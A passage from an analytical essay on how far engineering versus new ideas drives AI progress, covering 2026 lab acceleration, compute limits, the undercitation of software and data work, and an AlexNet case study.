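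The Google DeepMind result may also reflect delay, which would not favor either engineering or new ideas. In July, METR (2026) called progress in capabilities an inherently lagging measure, because it shows up only once a company has built the model. OpenAI's agents began working more hours than its people only in June, so a model that takes many months to plan, train and test would show little of the effect by autumn. Delay is the most convincing reason not to read too much into the result, and models released in 2027 should show whether that explanation is right.

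Human review also limits how much AI can speed up engineering. If writing a change takes four hours and checking it takes one, an agent that writes it instantly makes the whole job at most five times as fast, and less if unfamiliar code takes longer to check. The 88% of changes at Google DeepMind that still need people, and the interventions at OpenAI, are consistent with this limit. But checking, steering and debugging code are also engineering. If they are the bottleneck, engineering labor is still scarce, but the scarce part has shifted from writing code to making sure it works.

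The shortage of compute is better supported. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted the use of its strongest model, Astra, for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning with models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so the company evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips. In that situation, faster coding mostly adds more experiments to the queue.

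A shortage of chips lowers the value of writing more experiments, but it raises the value of work that reduces the chip time each experiment needs, such as a faster kernel or a data pipeline that doesn't leave chips idle. It also favors ideas whose benefits are visible in small runs. So this explanation doesn't favor ideas over engineering in general. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who studies how AI could speed up AI research, argues that compute can't be a very tight limit yet. If more labor has already doubled the pace at Anthropic, he reasons, the strongest versions of the claim that experiments are the bottleneck must be wrong. He still thinks compute could become the limit later. His argument depends on METR being right that AI labor caused most of the acceleration, which Tadepalli disputes.

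Only one of the usual explanations clearly favors ideas. If agents can build and run almost anything, but people still have to decide what is worth building, then progress is limited by judgment about which ideas to pursue. Making engineering easier would then bring ever smaller gains, while a good new idea would be more valuable than before because a team could try it within days. METR's tests of judgment support this explanation. The small share of planning in OpenAI's agent output supports it only weakly, because a plan may take a page and the code for it thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share even if researchers delegated all of it.

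This explanation accounts better for a limit on future gains than for what has happened so far. In April, Anthropic said its acceleration was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment." If that was still true in the fall, and if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, then automating engineering produced most of a large acceleration while people still chose the ideas. In that case, a shortage of engineering labor must have been slowing the company considerably.

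## Why engineering is undercounted in citations and credit

People who write the history of AI rely mainly on research papers and often judge a paper's importance by how many later papers cite it. Citations also affect who gets jobs, grants and prizes. Engineering is undercounted in this system because researchers often use software without citing it, reviewers favor new methods, and many engineers at large companies never publish their work.

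### Software that papers use but don't cite

Most measurements of software citation come from biology and medicine. *Software in the scientific literature* (Howison and Bullard, 2016) examined 90 randomly chosen biology articles. Only 39% of the software mentions in those articles had an entry in the reference list, according to *Understanding progress in software citation*, a later study that reused much of the 2016 method. In the other mentions, authors usually gave just the program's name, or the name with its maker and city, as they would for a laboratory instrument.

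The later study checked 210 mentions in coronavirus research published since 2016. *The role of software in science* describes a count in which a language model found 11.8 million mentions in 3.2 million articles from PubMed Central, a mainly biomedical archive. *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, 2026), a report on a NASA-funded workshop, cites other large studies with rates of 16–25%.

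| Source | Literature | Software with a formal citation |
|---|---|---|
| Howison and Bullard | Biology, 2000–2010 | 39% |
| *Understanding progress in software citation* | Coronavirus research since 2016 | 18% |
| *The role of software in science* | Computer science | about 40% |
| *The role of software in science* | Dentistry, nursing, materials science | as low as 5% |

Automatic counts of software mentions, like the one in PubMed Central, can be unreliable. In samples from two data sets, *Don't mention it* (Druskat, 2024) found that 54% of the mentions in one and 23% in the other weren't about software. The coronavirus study is more reliable because people checked each mention by hand. None of these studies measures machine-learning conferences directly. Computer scientists do comparatively well in the table, but it includes only those with articles in a biomedical archive.

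The true rates are probably lower, as Van-Lane and colleagues point out, because the studies can't count software that authors used but never mentioned. Formal citations also leave out many of the people who did the work. Of these citations, 84–89% point to an article about the software, whose authors may have written only the first version. An engineer who makes the program twice as fast five years later gets no credit when that article is cited.

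Libraries that other software relies on are even harder to see. *Biomedical open source software* calls them "doubly hidden", because papers often don't name even the packages that depend on them. Mockus (2026), in *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software*, searched a near-complete archive of public code and found 12,864 projects that depend on PyTorch and 1,567 that depend on einops, a much smaller library. Many of the PyTorch projects have nothing to do with science, but PyTorch's developers say that more than 70% of AI research implementations use it (*2024 year in review*, 2024).

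Mockus also compared how many projects depend on a piece of scientific software with how often the work that its developers link to it is cited. The rank correlation was only 0.13 overall and 0.21 within computer science. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking software by use and by citations gives the same order. Citations therefore seem to be a poor measure of how much software is used. However, some of the weakness in the correlation comes from missing data. In a test on 65 papers known to mention open-source software, Mockus's database had none of the links between the papers and the software.

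### What reviewers reward

Engineers who do write a paper have to get it past reviewers, and machine-learning conferences ask reviewers to judge novelty. At NIPS 2016 (now NeurIPS), reviewers scored papers from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including novelty, according to *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017). *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) observes that nearly every call for papers asks for novel work, but hardly any define the term. It argues that people usually take it to mean a new algorithm or model. By that definition, a faster implementation of an old algorithm would not count as novel, however useful it was.

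Some evidence shows how much these judgments matter. In 2022 and 2023, reviewers for ICLR, another leading conference, rated each paper's technical and empirical novelty. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) looks at papers on which the reviewers agreed. The technical rating matched the final decision for 93.5% of these papers, and the empirical rating matched it for 97.0%. Papers that every reviewer rated low were almost always rejected.

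This doesn't prove that those papers failed because they lacked novelty. Good papers tend to be both novel and well done, and the form combined novelty and significance in a single score. The match was also at least as close for empirical work as for technical work, so a paper with surprising measurements and no new method could apparently do well.

Performance may count for more than novelty. Birhane and colleagues analyzed the values appealed to in 100 highly cited machine-learning papers. Performance appeared in 87% of them, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), and novelty was only the sixth most common value, according to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). That should help engineers, since their work often improves performance. But claims of novelty in these papers mostly referred to a new method or a theoretical result.

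A researcher whose gains come from engineering therefore has a reason to present them as the result of an idea. Reviewers do resist this. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025), which examines reviews of 182 ICLR papers, finds that reviewers check authors' claims against earlier work instead of accepting them. But comparing a method with earlier papers doesn't show whether better tuning produced its gain, so the idea can get credit for what engineering achieved. For example, it took a separate study to trace most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to details of its code.

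*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) suggests that reviewers discourage this by preferring a paper that reports one simple idea that works and two that don't to a paper that combines all three, gets the same improvement and has no ablations. The first paper looks less impressive, but readers learn which change helped.

### The status of data work

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known study of attitudes to data work. The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 people applying AI to high-stakes problems such as cancer detection and landslides. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa.

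The title of "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work" quotes an interviewee who worked in healthcare in India. Work on models brought prestige because it led to publications and citations, which helped people get jobs. Improvements to data were hard to track and brought few rewards. Training reflected the same priorities. Courses used small, clean data sets, but 74% of the practitioners interviewed had to collect their own data from scratch, and many admitted they were unprepared for it.

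Sambasivan and colleagues found that 92% of the AI practitioners they interviewed had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes growing trouble later. For example, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed when images had small specks of dust on them. 45.3% of the practitioners had experienced two or more on a given project.

The 92% figure measures trouble with data, not how much of it came from a lack of recognition. The researchers traced a cascade to conflicting rewards, such as misaligned incentives, for 32.1% of participants, which is a more direct measure. The team recruited partly through personal contacts, and most participants worked at startups on medicine, farming or the environment rather than at frontier laboratories.

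Later work on machine-learning research supports this. In *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), one curator calls data "kind of a second-class citizen". *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that people often regard data work as an "engineering exercise", apparently a dismissive label. Reviewers of a recent analysis of ImageNet, the large set of labeled pictures, complained that the analysis proposed no new idea or method (*A quest through interconnected datasets*, 2024).

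Frontier companies may value data more than these researchers' colleagues do, judging by how much they spend on it. But that spending doesn't bring public credit to the people who do the work. Some of them, such as the experts who write training examples for outside suppliers, are usually anonymous.

### Work with no paper and no single author

When a company keeps its infrastructure secret, later researchers have nothing to cite. OpenAI openly left the model's architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Much of what outsiders know about the engineering of GPT-4.5 comes from a recorded conversation, which doesn't show up in counts of papers. The detailed reports from Meta, ByteDance and DeepSeek are exceptions, but even they describe only the fixes their engineers thought worth explaining.

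Many fixes are also too small for a paper of their own. Nobody would publish a separate paper on removing a few slow machines, as ByteDance's engineers did. Small gains can still add up. If 200 independent fixes each make training 0.3% faster, the total is

1.003²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8

which is close to what Amodei calls a medium-sized compute multiplier. If a single new method gave the same gain, its inventors could write a paper and other researchers would cite them by name. The 200 fixes may be the work of 50 people, and a historian would have trouble finding out who they were.

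Undercounting engineering affects what people choose to work on. Mockus describes a 2011 study by Howison and Herbsleb, who traced the software behind three scientific papers and interviewed 28 people. Scientists routinely used essential infrastructure without citing it, including a software collection that served more than 140 laboratories. Howison and Herbsleb predicted that people would therefore write too many separate packages, which can bring recognition, and put too little work into shared ones.

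### AlexNet, part by part

AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, is a good test case because its history is well documented and its parts are fairly easy to separate. Hsu (2025) recounts that history for the Computer History Museum in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*.

The main idea was old. Yann LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network was also convolutional and learned by backpropagation. The data came from Fei-Fei Li at Stanford, who began ImageNet in 2006 to cover every noun in English. Li's team collected pictures from the internet and paid gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them. When it was completed in 2009, ImageNet was several orders of magnitude larger than any earlier set of images.

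Ilya Sutskever, then a graduate student at the University of Toronto, thought that neural networks would improve with more data and saw ImageNet as a chance to prove it. He persuaded Alex Krizhevsky, a fellow student who was unusually good at making code run fast on GPUs, to work on it. Krizhevsky had already written GPU code for a convolutional network that worked on small images, and he extended it to use more than one GPU. He trained the network on two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house and spent about a year adjusting its settings and retraining it.

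DanNet, a rival to AlexNet from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, shows how much the engineering and data mattered. It was a convolutional network with the same central idea and fast GPU code, and it won four image-recognition contests in 2011. But the contests used smaller data sets, and the results didn't change the field. Most of what set AlexNet apart from earlier convolutional networks was scale, code and tuning, though it also included some newer ideas, such as dropout.

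| Part | Main contributors | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks and backpropagation | LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and others | Turing Award for LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (2018) |
| ImageNet | Li, her students, paid labelers | Separate, heavily cited paper; Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering for Li (2025) |
| GPU chips and programming tools | Nvidia | The same 2025 prize for its chief executive, Jensen Huang, among others |
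| GPU code for the network | Krizhevsky | First author of the AlexNet paper; the network's name |
| Training choices | Krizhevsky | The same paper |
| Decision to try ImageNet | Sutskever | Second author of the AlexNet paper |

Hinton, who supervised the project, told the museum that Sutskever "thought we should do it", Krizhevsky "made it work" and Hinton "got the Nobel Prize". Hinton's 2024 Nobel was for earlier work on neural networks, but his joke describes the general pattern well. The biggest scientific prizes went to people known for ideas, and Krizhevsky, who did most of the engineering, received none of them.

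Engineering still got a good deal of credit in this case. The network is named after Krizhevsky, and the paper had more than 172,000 citations by March 2025. It ranked eighth in *Nature*'s list of the century's most-cited papers, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars among the 25 most*. Google also bought the company the three researchers founded. The people who labeled the pictures got the least credit.

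A citation of AlexNet may refer to the architecture, the GPU code, or the fact that deep learning worked, and the citation count doesn't separate these. A historian who lists AlexNet as an idea would count all 172,000 citations in favor of ideas, including those for the engineering. The code was also much harder to study than the paper. The Computer History Museum released the original 2012 version only in March 2025, after five years of work with Google. Many of the programs shared as "AlexNet" before then were recreations based on the paper.

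### Engineering that does get cited

Some software is cited extremely often. *A Comprehensive Study of Groundbreaking Machine Learning Research* (2023) ranks machine-learning articles by their Web of Science citations through the end of 2022. The top two describe software: scikit-learn, a Python library with 29,958 citations, and LIBSVM, a library for an older type of classifier, with 25,550. Both rank above the papers on two ideas, dropout (19,590) and random forests (14,127). Scikit-learn was still first, with 30,449 citations, in a later count by *Classical Machine Learning* (2024).

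The ranking probably misses many conference papers, since AlexNet isn't in the top ten. But it shows that researchers will cite software when there is an obvious paper to cite. The papers on PyTorch and FlashAttention also have thousands of citations each. These projects all have a name, a paper and many direct users, whereas a repair to a company's data pipeline usually has none of these.

Researchers may also give software more credit in conversation than in print. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) studied how research on language processing has changed. Participants named software toolkits among the influences on the field, but the authors found it difficult to count mentions of the toolkits in papers. "Moses", for example, is both a translation toolkit and the name of several researchers.

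Within a company, a manager can see who rescued a training run and reward that person with pay or promotion, even if no one publishes the work. There are also prizes for software, such as the one the Association for Computing Machinery has awarded since 1983, when Unix won. So engineers may get too little public credit without being badly treated, and the problem may be worse for historians than for engineers.

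### Whether the remedies work

Campaigners have spent years trying to improve software citation, with poor results so far. In 2016 a group called FORCE11 published principles under which authors should cite the software itself, with a permanent identifier, and not just a related article. In the coronavirus study, only three of the 210 mentions cited the software itself, and none of them included a permanent identifier. In PubMed Central, the share of software with a formal citation hardly changed from 2009 to 2021.

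Asking for citations seems to help a little. In Howison and Bullard's sample, 18% of the packages came with a request to cite them in a particular way, and 7% of all mentions followed such a request. In the coronavirus sample, requests were about three times as common (56% of packages), but mentions that followed one were not quite twice as common (13%). Many developers still don't ask. In October 2022, only 45% of the programs in a register of astronomy software had citation instructions, despite repeated reminders from the people who run it (*It's your software! Get it cited the way you want!* (2022)).

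Van-Lane and colleagues think journal editors could do the most, because they can make proper citation a condition of publication. They also suggest that preprint servers automatically check each new paper for software mentioned in the text but missing from the references. This seems promising, since it would reach authors who don't care about the issue. *A Practical Primer on Software Citation in Research* (2026) extends the advice to machine learning and tells researchers to check whether the models and data sets they use also come with citation requests.

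Even if everyone followed citation guidelines perfectly, a lot of AI engineering would go uncited. Van-Lane and colleagues say that generic infrastructure, such as an operating system or a compiler, usually doesn't need a citation. That is sensible for astronomers, but in a large AI training run, compilers and communication software can determine how much useful work the chips do.

Contribution statements show who did what, which a list of authors doesn't. The GPT-4 report has one of the most detailed, with people listed under headings such as data, distributed training infrastructure, hardware correctness and even "training run babysitting", so it credits work that most papers leave out. However, the report's requested citation is "OpenAI (2023)", which doesn't name any of these people. The list also doesn't show how much each task improved the model, and neither do the notes in the Transformer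 and DeepSeek-R1 papers.

Separate tracks and journals give engineers and data specialists somewhere to publish. NeurIPS started a track for data sets and benchmarks in 2021. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent* (2024) compared 232 papers from the track's first three years with articles in data journals. It found that 65% of the NeurIPS papers discussed limits on how far their data would generalize, compared with 8% of the journal articles. The track evidently encourages careful documentation, but this doesn't show that data work has gained status, and curators were still complaining in 2024.

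The *Journal of Open Source Software*, which publishes peer-reviewed papers about research software, is the best sign that a dedicated outlet can improve credit. Among its packages, the correlation between use and citations was 0.35, compared with 0.13 for the main group of scientific software that Mockus studied. The correlation may be higher partly because each package has one obvious paper to cite. But Mockus could also match these packages to their papers more reliably, and that alone would raise the correlation.

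### What a history built from papers gets wrong

If engineering is less likely than ideas to appear in papers, a history based on papers will overstate ideas. Suppose ideas contribute I and engineering contributes E to some period of progress, and papers cover a share p_I of the ideas and p_E of the engineering. The ratio that a historian sees is

(p_I × I) / (p_E × E)

which is too high by a factor of p_I / p_E. If the two contributions are equal, and papers cover 80% of the ideas but 40% of the engineering, ideas will seem to account for two-thirds of the progress instead of half. These percentages are only an illustration. The citation studies suggest which way the error goes, but they measure references to software, mostly outside AI, and can't give its size.

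Ideas also lose citations once everyone knows them. Researchers who train a network with backpropagation rarely cite the people who invented the method. But a historian will still find the original papers, and won't find a bug fix that nobody described.

The same bias affects experiments. Narang and colleagues could test so many changes to the Transformer only because the inventors had published them. Gundlach and colleagues also chose well-known changes for their ablations. Outside researchers can't measure the value of an unpublished data filter or scheduling fix by removing it. Ablations may also undervalue an idea if its inventors kept the best version secret.

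Secrecy might even reverse the bias. Sutskever wouldn't describe his ideas about generalization, and OpenAI didn't publish how it trained o1. But companies have some good reasons to share infrastructure. Meta developed PyTorch and gave it away, and Nvidia benefits when software such as Megatron-LM makes its chips more useful. If companies now guard their best ideas more closely than their tools, recent papers could understate how much ideas contribute.

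For that to happen, companies would have to hide ideas at a much higher rate than engineering. In the example, if companies withheld half of each, the historian's ratio would be just as wrong. They would have to publish only half as large a share of their ideas as of their engineering to cancel the error, and an even smaller share to reverse it.

Secret ideas also tend to become public. Hassabis estimates that open-source developers catch up with them in about six months, and DeepSeek published its own method for training reasoning models within months of o1's release. The idea then enters the literature, though the wrong company may get the credit. But when engineers at a second company solve the same cluster problem as the first, they may well keep their solution secret too, so it still doesn't appear in the literature.

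This makes the usual bias toward ideas in citations and credit fairly likely for the 2010s, when companies published many of their important methods. The bias is less certain for the years since GPT-4, because outside counts can't include ideas that are still secret. A company could settle the question for one of its own models by listing every change that improved it, how much each one helped, and which ones it published.
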